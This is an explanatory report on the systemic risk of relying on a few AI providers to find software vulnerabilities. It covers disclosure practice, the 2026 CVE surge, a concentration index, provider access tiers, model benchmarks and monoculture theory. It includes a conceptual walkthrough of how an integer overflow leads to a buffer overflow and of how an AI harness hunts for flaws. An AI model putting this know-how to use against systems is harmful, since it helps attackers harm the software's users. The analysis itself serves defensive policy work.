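# Systemic risk from concentrating vulnerability discovery in a few AI providers

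## The argument and the terms it uses

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use to make the program do something its owner forbids, such as revealing a password file or running the attacker's code. For decades people looked for flaws by reading source code and running conventional testing tools on it, but AI models now do much of that work. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that AI systems have found flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them since Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

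A finder is any person, conventional tool or AI model that searches for vulnerabilities. A provider is a company that trains such an AI model and serves it to others. The best-known providers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If much of the world comes to rely on these few companies to find flaws in its software, a weakness at one of them, or one they share, could hurt a great many software users at once. This argument rests on several separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

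### From coding mistake to installed patch

A vulnerability can start from a small mistake, as one did in Blender, a free 3D animation program. According to the public description that Rapid7's *CVE 100K* (2018) reprints, a specially made video file could cause an "integer overflow" in the part of Blender that plays animations. That led to a "buffer overflow", which could let an attacker run code on the victim's machine.

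Flaws of this type usually start with a multiplication. The program reads a picture's width and height from the file, multiplies them, and reserves that many bytes of memory. A 32-bit number can't exceed 4,294,967,295. Suppose the file gives the dimensions as 65,536 by 65,537, at one byte per pixel. The true product is slightly too big for 32 bits, so the result wraps round, like a car's odometer, to 65,536. Because the programmer made one mistake, leaving out a check on the size, the program reserves only 65,536 bytes and then starts writing four billion bytes into them. The surplus overwrites whatever is next in memory, and an attacker who chose those bytes carefully can get the processor to execute them.

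The finder of such a flaw can use it, sell it or report it. Researchers who report it normally write in private to the software's maintainers, who may be a company's security team or, for many open-source projects, a few volunteers. The report opens an embargo, the period in which everyone involved keeps the flaw secret while the maintainers reproduce the problem and write and test a patch. The two sides agree on a publication date, and the finder usually also sets a limit, often ninety days, after which the details are published whether or not a patch exists. Under this arrangement, called coordinated disclosure, the secrecy keeps working instructions for exploiting the flaw away from attackers, and the deadline keeps a slow vendor from delaying indefinitely. When one flaw affects many products, a clearinghouse may run the embargo. A clearinghouse is a body that pools reports before publication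 and coordinates repairs.

Secrecy also limits how many people can help with the repair, and in 2026 some maintainers decided that it was no longer worth the trouble for less severe flaws. Since 26 October, the project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public and kept a private channel for high and critical ones (Cornelißen, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). More than 90% of the reports curl had received in recent years fell below "high", so the embargo now applies to only a small share of the kinds of reports it receives.

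When the patch is ready, the maintainers release it and an entry appears in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. *Vulnerability Summary for the Week of November 24, 2025* (2025), a bulletin from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes CVE as a naming standard. Each flaw gets one identifier (Blender's was CVE-2017-2906), so that a vendor, a scanning tool and a hospital's IT department all use the same name for it. Several organisations have authority to issue the identifiers, including software vendors and the code-hosting site GitHub. A separate standard, CVSS, grades severity.

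The last step is for the user to install the patch. Until then the user is worse off than before the patch was published, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see where to look for the flaw. Greig (2026), in *Google*, relays an example from Google's Threat Intelligence Group. An autonomous research agent from the firm Hacktron AI found a flaw in software from BeyondTrust, a maker of remote-access products. Google observed one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of public disclosure, and five more by the seventh day. The attackers stole data and installed further malware.

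Security researchers call a flaw like BeyondTrust's an n-day once it is patched and public. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before the vendor knows about it, so no patch exists and users can do little. Google's researchers attributed the rise in exploitation in 2026 to quick, targeted use of high-risk flaws and saw no surge in new zero-days. In June CISA ordered US federal agencies to set their patching deadlines based on whether the internet can reach the system, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can fully automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. In the worst case, Cornelißen notes, an agency has three days to patch and must also check whether someone has already broken in. Three days is only slightly less time than the attackers took in the BeyondTrust case.

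### How an AI model searches for flaws

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To find vulnerabilities, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it code to examine, lets it use tools and make repeated attempts, and checks its findings.

To find the Blender flaw, a harness would place the source code in a sandbox, an isolated machine that keeps any damage from spreading. It would let the model list files, search them, compile the program and run it. The model reads the code that loads video and flags a multiplication that appears to have no size check. It then builds a video file with the dangerous dimensions, and the harness opens that file in Blender while a monitoring tool watches for writes outside the reserved memory. If Blender crashes at the flagged line, that is evidence of the flaw. If nothing happens, the harness returns the output to the model, which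 changes the file or drops the lead. A further step tries to reproduce the crash from scratch, discards duplicates, and turns what is left into a report that a maintainer can test.

Confirming flaws works better as a separate step from finding them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) warns developers that an agent doing both at once often dismisses real flaws. It also advises running the model repeatedly, with several approaches, until new runs turn up nothing useful, because the output varies and a single run will probably miss things that later runs would catch.

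That advice addresses only one kind of miss. A finder's miss rate is the share of existing vulnerabilities that it fails to report. Repeated runs reduce the misses that are due to chance, but not those in the finder's blind spot, the set of vulnerabilities it keeps missing however often it runs. If twenty runs of one model find nothing, the code may be clean or the remaining flaws may all lie in that model's blind spot, and a developer cannot tell which from the runs alone. This is why OpenSSF's "several approaches" are important, provided they really do differ.

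The results depend on the harness as well as the model, so two organisations that rent the same model can have quite different systems for finding vulnerabilities. Mozilla built its own harness on its existing infrastructure for fuzzing, a conventional technique that feeds a program large amounts of malformed input until something breaks. Using this harness with Claude Mythos Preview, the team found and fixed 271 bugs for one release of Firefox, according to the *Vulnerability Forecast Update* from FIRST, an international association of security-response teams.

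Models also write patches, with less success. OpenSSF warns that AI patches often fix a symptom rather than the cause, break related features or introduce new security problems, and it tells developers to require automated tests and human review before accepting one. Many model findings take a long time to reach an accepted patch. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings through its Project Glasswing, but only 126 had become published CVEs by mid-2026, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). The rest may still have been with maintainers, duplicated other findings or not qualified for a CVE.

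### The scale of 2026

The CVE catalogue took until 24 April 2018 to reach its first 100,000 entries. In 2026 it added about as many in less than eleven months. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, had counted 100,222 for the year by the afternoon of 13 November. The tracking site CVE.ICU showed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. By either count, the total had more than doubled with six weeks of the year left. In September, experts had projected 96,000 for the full year.

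*Antallet kjente sårbarheter har eksplodert* (Jørgenrud, 2026) gives the most recent published figure, again a round 100,000 for the year so far, as of 25 November. The true number was almost certainly higher by then. Google's researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, and at August's pace the twelve days after 13 November would have added about 4,000.

Nobody has counted how much of this rise is due to AI. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI-driven search accounts for "a majority of what we're seeing", which is an expert's estimate. VulnCheck could attribute only 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of the year. The two statements can both be true, since the rise steepened over the summer and a CVE entry need not name the tool used to find the vulnerability.

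Changes in how vulnerabilities are recorded also explain part of the rise. FIRST's *Vulnerability Forecast Update* found that GitHub's volume of security advisories rose 449% in a year, partly because of a larger staff and a campaign to assign identifiers to old cases. VulnCheck's CVE entries rose 3,119% as it worked through a backlog that no other body had processed. As Poleg points out in *Software vulnerabilities published per month*, a CVE count measures reporting activity. It depends on how many people are looking for vulnerabilities and how many organisations are allowed to file entries, so it is a poor gauge of how insecure software has become.

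The number of vulnerabilities known to be exploited has grown more slowly than the number published. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports figures from Talos, Cisco's threat-research unit, showing that published CVEs rose 105% in a year while additions to CISA's list of flaws known to be exploited rose 37%. Microsoft's monthly patch release averaged about 100 advisories before June and contained 1,415 in October, one of them for a flaw that attackers had already exploited. VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit a steady 1.4% or so of all published CVEs. Because the total has doubled, a steady share still means many more exploited flaws. Attackers are also exploiting flaws sooner. The median time from publication to first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

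Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. If so, the flaws left in that code will increasingly be ones that today's models do not find. A falling count of discovered flaws would then look the same whether the software had become safe or the models had found all the flaws they could.

### What makes a risk systemic

Systemic risk is the risk that one fault or event harms a large part of a system together, not just the party where it began. A large loss is not systemic if it stays with one party. For example, Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found, according to Hendrix and Faler. The work is expensive, but only Bank of America pays for it, and other banks can carry on as before.

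If 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a crippling break-in this year, and the break-ins are independent, about ten hospitals will suffer one. The chance of thirty or more is below one in a million. If instead all 1,000 run the same program, and the whole 1% comes from a single undiscovered flaw in it, the average is still ten a year, but there is a 99% chance that no hospital is hit and a 1% chance that all of them are hit at once. When ten hospitals close, ambulances can take patients to others nearby and outside engineers can come to help, but when all 1,000 close, there is nowhere else to take patients and the engineers are needed everywhere at the same time.

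Real cases fall between these extremes, and a systemic event can happen without an attacker. In November 2026, Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration all had outages within about a week, and hurried patches were the suspected cause, according to press reports.

### The five premises

Set out in steps, the argument that reliance on a few providers creates a systemic risk runs as follows.

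1. A few providers' models do most of the finding and patching of vulnerabilities.
2. Those models miss the same flaws.
3. Someone else can find what they miss.
4. Shared software spreads the harm.
5. The same few providers are targets for attackers, and they can withdraw their service.

Harm can arise by three routes, and one can fail without ruling out the others. The route through a shared blind spot requires both premise 2 and premise 3. If the providers' models miss different flaws, one will tend to catch what another misses, so a user who runs two of them is much safer. If the models miss the same flaws but nobody else can find them either, the flaws remain in the code and do no damage.

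The two premises are in some tension, because an attacker who rents the same models as the defenders will mostly see what the defenders see. To exploit the blind spot, the attacker has to search differently, for example with a gifted human specialist, a conventional tool, or a model from outside the small group. The route therefore depends on a fairly particular situation, in which defenders have converged on one way of searching and at least one capable attacker has not.

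Premise 5 supplies the other two routes, neither of which requires a blind spot. One is the compromise of a provider. A provider whose models find thousands of flaws may hold the details of many that nobody has patched yet, and a thief who copied those details would have zero-days ready to use. This danger grows as models get better at finding flaws, so a model with no blind spots would close off the first route but make a theft more damaging.

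The remaining route is withdrawal. A provider may raise its prices, restrict access, suffer a long outage or receive a government order to stop. Users who have let their other ways of finding flaws lapse would then lose their defence at the same time, while attackers with their own tools carried on.

Premise 4 matters more to the first two routes than to the third. The Java flaw that came to light in November illustrates its effect on the first two. Java runs at government agencies and at about 90% of Fortune 500 companies, so a single flaw in it, whether overlooked or stolen, exposes them all. Withdrawal would hurt even users who have no software in common, because they share the provider. All three routes depend on premise 1, which is a matter of degree. If vulnerability discovery turns out to be spread over many independent parties, all three pose less risk.

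APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, observes that many open-source projects are only now getting sustained scrutiny. Even a single AI finder with blind spots is a clear gain for a project that nobody examined before, so the argument about concentration does not imply that the world would be safer without AI finders. The fair comparison is with the same amount of searching by more varied finders, to see how much safety the variety would add and what it would require.

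## How concentrated the finding of vulnerabilities is

In spring 2026, Naveen Sunkavally, a researcher at the security firm Horizon3, found a flaw in Apache ActiveMQ, which passes messages between other programs. Attackers have since exploited the flaw. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Sunkavally described the discovery as "80% Claude" (Anthropic's model), with some gift-wrapping by a human.

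Anthropic trained the model used in that discovery and decides which security work its customers may do with it. The Apache Software Foundation handled the report and Apache's developers had to write the patch, and Anthropic had no say over either step. The models, the permission to use them, the coordination of reports and the writing of patches can each be concentrated or spread out independently of the others.

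### An index of concentration

Economists measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each firm's share and adding up the squares. The same sum works for vulnerabilities. If finder 1 found a share s₁ of all the flaws, finder 2 a share s₂, and so on, the index is

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

H is the probability that two flaws picked at random came from the same finder. It equals 1 if one finder found every flaw. 1/H is the effective number of finders, meaning the number of equally productive finders that would give the same H.

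Suppose three finders account for 60, 30 and 10 per cent of discoveries. Then H = 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, and 1/H is about 2.2. The smallest finder contributes so little that discovery is only slightly less concentrated than it would be with two equal finders.

Measured concentration depends on whether shares are calculated for finders or for the models they use. If the two larger finders are security firms that rent the same model, the shares at the model layer are 90 and 10 per cent. H rises to 0.82 and the effective number of models is 1.2, although the finders are the same.

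### What the public records show

GitHub reported in spring 2026 that no single reporter accounted for more than about 3% of its vulnerability reports, and no project for more than about 7%. If no reporter's share is above 0.03, each squared share is at most 0.03 times the share itself, so the index H is at most 0.03 and there are at least 33 effective reporters. Reporting to GitHub is clearly not concentrated, but the use of models to find the vulnerabilities could be. If all the reporters were using Claude, the effective number of models would be one.

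Credits in vulnerability records can't show how concentrated discovery is among AI providers, because they generally name people and companies rather than the AI tools they used. Even those names are often missing. Syed (2026), in *Reporter attribution is absent from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records*, found that GitHub shows a finder's name on its advisory pages but omits it from the records that other programs download. The US government's National Vulnerability Database has no credits. The CVE format has an optional field for them, but Syed suspects that organisations may leave it empty to avoid disputes over who found what. A partial count by reporter may be possible from databases such as GCVE, which lists the records that credit a given contributor.

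VulnCheck attributed 1,061 CVEs to AI in the first half of 2026. If that total includes all 126 of Anthropic's published CVEs from Glasswing, they make up about 12% of it. This is a poor estimate of Anthropic's share because it leaves out vulnerabilities found by people like Sunkavally, who used Claude but don't work for Anthropic, and flaws that companies find and fix in their own code without requesting a CVE.

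The second omission is large. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). By 13 November, VulnCheck had counted fewer CVEs from all finders for the whole year, at 100,222. The 129,000 comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. Nobody has published a comparable survey of OpenAI's or Google's users, so Glasswing's share of the total can't be calculated.

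H for models therefore can't be calculated from the public data. The Glasswing figure makes it likely that Anthropic's share was large in mid-2026, but it could have been 30% or 80%, and the effective number of models is very different in the two cases.

Counting the organisations that use AI to find vulnerabilities doesn't help much to measure concentration either. Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* named eight active programmes, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Horizon3. Sunkavally used Anthropic's model, Claude, at Horizon3, so the eight programmes may rely on fewer than eight models.

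### Who may use the models

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations and promised up to $100 million in usage credits (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic chose them for their reach and estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. The new members included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

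About 200 organisations is a small fraction of the "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said were likely to need such tools.

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a broader Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. The terms below are those in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Work allowed | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
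|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Glasswing's members move into the Specialized tier, where Anthropic reviews applications together with the US government. Customers normally have to let Anthropic retain their data so it can monitor for misuse. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A security firm needs further approval to use the models for its clients, and Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let clients prompt the model themselves.

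These rules now matter more than the supply of models. Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can pay to use, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which is limited to vetted organisations, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. But Fable has safeguards that block most cybersecurity work, so a small company without approval can use the model but not the cybersecurity abilities it needs.

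Cost is also a barrier, though prices are falling. Once the credits ran out, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments that providers bill by) and $125 per million output tokens. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40, about a third as much. At a CVE Program forum in July (CVE Program, 2026), Ken Williams of the chip and software company Broadcom still named cost and access as constraints that affect some organisations and researchers more than others.

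Many people use Mythos through other products. It has run inside Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, since August, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that security companies would build it into their own products. On 8 October Anthropic (2026) began offering open-source projects free, regular scans with its strongest models. This gives good tools to people who had none, but it also means that a hospital could buy scanners from two vendors and believe they work independently when both use the same model.

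OpenAI also offers its most capable cybersecurity models to approved defenders, through Trusted Access for Cyber, and in May 2026 it announced Daybreak, its own vulnerability-finding effort. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this as a new centre of power, because two AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools.

Big Sleep, an agent from Google DeepMind and Google's Project Zero team, found a flaw in the widely used database SQLite in 2024. In October 2025, DeepMind announced CodeMender, an agent that also writes patches. Microsoft unveiled MDASH in May 2026, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026). Microsoft calls MDASH a multi-model system, so how much it diversifies vulnerability discovery depends on whose models it uses.

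The programmes share many of their users. Google and Microsoft are both members of Glasswing while they develop their own finders. Chrome's published CVEs rose 563% in a year, and Garrity suspects that a combination of Mythos and Google's models caused the rise. The security company Palo Alto Networks used Mythos, Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber together for over a month. The biggest software companies already have two or more finders, while smaller organisations are more likely to depend on one.

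### Who handles the reports and writes the patches

Coordination is much more concentrated among those who send vulnerability reports than among the hundreds of vendors and projects that receive and handle them. Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and it decides with a few helpers what to report and when. According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), six outside security firms did most of the work of checking the findings. They and Anthropic had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos rated high or critical, and 90.6% were real.

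By September, Anthropic had 26,153 findings from this work, but only 2,736 had reached its public ledger, as Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Anthropic says human checking is the bottleneck. Of the findings in the ledger, maintainers had fixed 202, and another 2,096 were with maintainers but not confirmed as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 findings patched, which Garrity could not reconcile with the ledger's 202.

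Anthropic supports two joint efforts to coordinate fixes, Akrites and Gold Eagle, and CISA expects AI companies to play a bigger role in the CVE Program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. Daniel Larson of CISA told the July forum that AI tools also find flaws in abandoned projects, where it is unclear who should assign an identifier. Such cases go to a few issuers of last resort, whose queues are growing.

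Patching is the least concentrated layer for now. The 202 fixed findings were spread over 113 projects, each with its own maintainers who decide what to accept. But AI is starting to write the patches that people approve. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security used a single model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code. At the July forum, Chris Nims of the bank Capital One discussed AI-written fixes, about 80% of which needed no human changes, though people still reviewed them. If AI-written fixes become normal, thousands of independent maintainers will be approving patches written by two or three models.

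### Whether another model can replace the leader

A provider's large share of discoveries matters less if users can switch to another provider. If Anthropic had found 80% of all flaws with a model no better than four others, its customers could replace it within weeks. Security writer Bruce Schneier thinks this is roughly the situation. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he writes that the supposed superiority of Mythos at finding vulnerabilities is "just not true" and complains that Anthropic won't release the details needed to check its results.

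The company Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, has run two tests on the question, and they seem to contradict each other.

In April Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested whether five other models could find two flaws that Mythos Preview had found. One was a 27-year-old mistake that let anyone crash a computer running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The other let an attacker run code on FreeBSD, a related system, through its file-sharing service. Semgrep gave the models the whole source file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability, eight times per model. In 40 attempts on the OpenBSD file, one run, by Qwen 3.6-plus (which Semgrep classifies as open-source), picked the right function as its main finding, and no run explained the flaw fully. On the FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 did so twice and the other models never did.

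Semgrep then gave the models only the function that contained the flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 now at least partly recognised both flaws in all eight runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro still missed the OpenBSD flaw every time. DeepSeek R1 once described all the elements of that flaw but concluded that the code was safe.

Finding a vulnerability involves deciding where to look among thousands of functions, nearly all of them harmless. A test that gives a model the right function skips this step, and it doesn't measure how often the model would flag harmless functions. The security company AISLE showed that other models could recognise the flaws from Mythos's announcement, but the models had received a precise description of how the flaws worked, so this is weak evidence that they could have found them.

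Semgrep's test has its own bias, however. It used only flaws that Mythos was already known to have found, which favors Mythos. Mythos might have done poorly on a list of flaws that GPT-5.4 had found first. Semgrep also didn't run Mythos on the same prompts, so the test doesn't show how often Mythos would succeed under those conditions.

The August test, in Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026), avoided the first problem. Semgrep used four codebases in which people had confirmed 144 flaws, all of a single type called insecure direct object reference (IDOR). A web shop has this flaw if customers can see somebody else's order by changing the order number in the web address. Semgrep measured precision, the share of a model's reports that were correct, and recall, the share of the known flaws that it found (100% minus the miss rate).

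| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, in Claude Security | 80.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 76.3% | 24.4% |
| GLM 5.2 (open-weight) | 82.6% | 16.0% |

Mythos found 20 of the 144 flaws and ranked 15th of 17 on recall. GLM 5.2, which anyone can download, did better on both measures for $4.29 a run.

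This doesn't show that Mythos is a weak model. Semgrep could only run it inside Claude Security, a harness set up to look for many types of flaw, while the other models had no scaffolding beyond a prompt. Semgrep also scored Mythos with an AI judge and the others with fixed matching rules. The harness alone can make a large difference, and GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied by a factor of 6.5 across three harnesses. Semgrep sells a harness, so it has an interest in this finding, though speakers at the CVE forum made the same point. The August test compares a product that customers could buy against some alternatives. For a company worried about IDOR flaws, that comparison is useful, and the leading model was easy to replace.

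The two tests are compatible because they involved different types of flaw. The April flaws were deep inside operating system code, where a model has to work out how several rare conditions combine. An IDOR flaw is a missing check on whether a user is allowed to access what they request. Mythos could be far ahead of other models at finding the operating system flaws but ordinary at finding IDOR flaws.

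XBOW, a company that automates break-in tests, gave Mythos Preview its most enthusiastic review, calling it a "significant step up over all existing models" on XBOW's benchmark of web exploits. Exploits are working attacks, and a model may be better at turning a flaw into an attack than at finding the flaw. Anthropic also chose the quotation, for its May update. Two academic benchmarks on which Mythos Preview led, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, have similar limits because they measure exploit writing and Anthropic supported their development.

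Evidence from curl, a heavily examined program, points the other way. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received five "confirmed" vulnerabilities from a Mythos scan, and his team accepted one. Earlier AI tools had already led to hundreds of fixes in curl. A new model is probably most valuable on code that no comparable tool has examined, and part of Mythos's early success may be due to its having been the first to search such code.

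OpenAI's models are the obvious replacement for Mythos. GPT-6 Cyber scores 61% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, against 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. These scores can't really be compared because each lab's comes from a different set of tasks, so they don't establish that OpenAI is only about one version behind. Before switching, a company would need results from Mythos and its main rivals run in the same harness on whole codebases containing many types of flaw, and none of the tests described here provide them.

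### How long a lead lasts

Google held a strong position in this field long before language models were used to find vulnerabilities. It set up Project Zero in 2014 to look for zero-days in widely used software, including other companies' products. Since 2016 its OSS-Fuzz service has fuzzed open-source projects continuously and free of charge. Google reports that OSS-Fuzz had helped to fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects by May 2025. Many of those projects had no other regular security testing, so they depended on fuzzing and on Google's willingness to keep providing it.

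Reliance on Google's OSS-Fuzz was easier to undo than today's reliance on a few AI providers. The fuzzing programs that OSS-Fuzz runs are open source, so another organisation with enough computers could take over if Google stopped, but no other organisation could run Mythos if Anthropic stopped serving it.

Heavy use of one method has left flaws undiscovered. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg that had gone unnoticed for 16 years, even though automated tests had run the faulty line five million times. More tests of the same kind would probably not have found it.

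Anthropic does not expect its lead to last. On 2 June it predicted that many other companies would have "Mythos-class" models within six to twelve months, between December 2026 and June 2027. The prediction will be hard to check because no one has defined the term. Anthropic's ordinary models have already caught up with its older restricted ones on a test called CVE Rediscovery. Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scores 81.3%, compared with 78.3% for the restricted Mythos 5.1 and 89.6% for its successor, Mythos 5.2.

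A short lead doesn't by itself make discovery less concentrated. Suppose provider A finds 90% of flaws in the first half of a year and provider B finds 10%, and they swap shares in the second half. Over the whole year each finds half, so H is 0.5 and there are two effective finders. Within each half, however, H is 0.82 and there are only 1.2 effective finders.

The relevant figure depends on how harm might arise. For blind spots, it is closer to the yearly figure, because B searches the same code after A and can catch what A missed. For a sudden withdrawal, it is the figure on the day it happens, when nine-tenths of discovery would stop at once.

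## Monoculture and correlated failure in theory

Having a second provider search the same code makes that code safer only if the second finds flaws that the first missed. Market shares can't show whether it will. Two providers could each account for half of all discoveries and still overlook the same flaws, in which case a user who paid for both would be no better protected than a user who paid for one.

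Security experts have argued since the late 1990s about monoculture, in which a population relies on one component, or on near copies of it, and so shares its faults. Their debate is mostly about how far a shared fault spreads. Reliability engineers have studied correlated failure, in which two or more systems fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance, and their work gives a formula for how much a second search is worth.

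### Monoculture in the software itself

The term "monoculture" comes from farming. Ireland grew a single variety of potato in the 1840s, and one disease destroyed the crop. Geer suggests in *monoculture on the back of the envelope* that the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to apply the term to software, in 1997.

The best-known version of the argument is *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a paper about Microsoft by seven security experts. It cited a market researcher's figure that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, had recently spread through millions of Windows machines. They spread easily because nearly every computer they reached had the same vulnerabilities.

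The authors mainly argued that redundancy and diversification protect against different things. If a disk breaks in a bank's Windows server, a spare Windows server will probably still work. But a worm that gets into the first server can get into the spare the same way. Only a different kind of system would help, so the authors wanted governments to break up the monoculture. The trade association that published the report had already warned about Microsoft's dominance during the US antitrust case, but it said in its introduction that it and the authors had reached their conclusions independently.

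Bruce Schneier, one of the seven, later found three weaknesses in the argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010). First, computers with the same operating system still have different firewalls, settings and patches. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity is expensive, because a company that runs two operating systems needs experts in both. One system locked down by experts may be safer than two run by people who know each less well. Third, two systems add little diversity compared with the hundreds of varieties of potato in South America. A second system may even make a network less secure if an attacker can enter through any machine, because it adds another set of flaws to try.

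Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (not Schneier) of Cornell University examined a US Air Force plan to put almost identical software on all its desktop computers. In 2007, the Air Force asked for a workshop on the risks. The workshop report, which appears in Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, sorts attacks by what they exploit. A configuration attack exploits a mistake by the person who set up the computer. A monoculture helps here, because experts can prepare one good configuration for everyone. A technology attack exploits a programmer's mistake, and a monoculture makes it worse because every machine has the same mistake. A trust attack starts from one compromised machine and exploits the trust that its neighbours place in it. Diversity makes this easier, because the attacker only needs to compromise the weakest machine in the group.

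Birman and Schneider told the Air Force to go ahead with the monoculture but to add automated diversity. Each computer would run the same program with a different, random memory layout, so an attack written for one layout would usually fail on another. This costs much less than buying several operating systems. But the protection depends on chance, and a failed attack often crashes the program, which is a serious problem for a system that has to stay available. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, concluded that a monoculture with automated diversity was a sensible defence and that the usual view of monocultures was too simple.

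AI finders mostly look for programmers' mistakes, the kind of flaw that a monoculture spreads. But the debate doesn't apply directly to AI finders, because Geer and his critics were arguing about computers that all run the same program, and companies that rent the same AI finder may run quite different programs.

### When the inspector is shared

Suppose a hospital follows the advice of Geer and colleagues and runs half its computers on Windows and half on Linux. A worm written for Windows can then disable at most half of them. But if the developers of both systems check their code with the same AI model, and that model tends to overlook flaws in which two processes use the same memory at the wrong moment, both systems will tend to keep flaws of that type. The hospital has diversified its software but not how that software is inspected, and it can't tell this from the products it bought.

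The resulting danger affects a wider range of software than a software monoculture does, but attacks usually spread more slowly. One worm could infect millions of Windows machines because they all had the same flaw in the same place. A shared inspector misses different flaws of a similar type in different programs, so an attacker has to find each one and write a separate attack for it. However, if many products share a flawed component, as with Java, one attack may work against many of them.

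Schneier's point about varied firewalls and settings still holds, because they limit what an attacker can do with any single flaw. His objection about cost is weaker for vulnerability discovery, since adding a second finder doesn't require training staff to run a second operating system, though somebody has to check the extra reports.

His weakest-machine objection no longer applies. A network with two operating systems is exposed to the flaws of both, but a program checked by two finders keeps only the flaws both missed. As long as the patches are sound, a second finder can't add flaws to the program, though the money spent on it is wasted if it finds nothing new.

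### A better shared algorithm can lower total welfare

Each company has a good reason to choose the most accurate vulnerability finder it can get, but if they all do, the group may end up worse off, even without a disaster. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved a result of this kind for hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available. Welfare is the total value of the people hired.

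If the algorithm mistakenly ranks a mediocre candidate second and both firms use it, the firm that hires first takes the top candidate and the other gets the mediocre one. If both use human evaluators, each ranking is a little worse, but the firm that hires second has its own ranking with different mistakes, so it may notice a good candidate whom the first evaluator underrated.

The theorem needs two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either ranking must still be better, on average, than the second candidate in that ranking. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, because that rival is more likely to leave a good candidate behind. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm is better off using, regardless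 of what the other firm does. Yet both firms would hire better people on average if neither used it.

The losses in their examples are small. In one with three candidates, welfare is about 4% lower when both firms use the algorithm. In another with three firms, welfare per firm differs by only 0.001 (0.551 versus 0.552). The effect can also vanish. Under one standard model of ranking errors, a fresh ranking and the shared one are worth exactly the same to the firm that hires second. Under another, with fifteen candidates, that firm does better by copying its rival's ranking. An algorithm far more accurate than the human evaluators is better for everyone.

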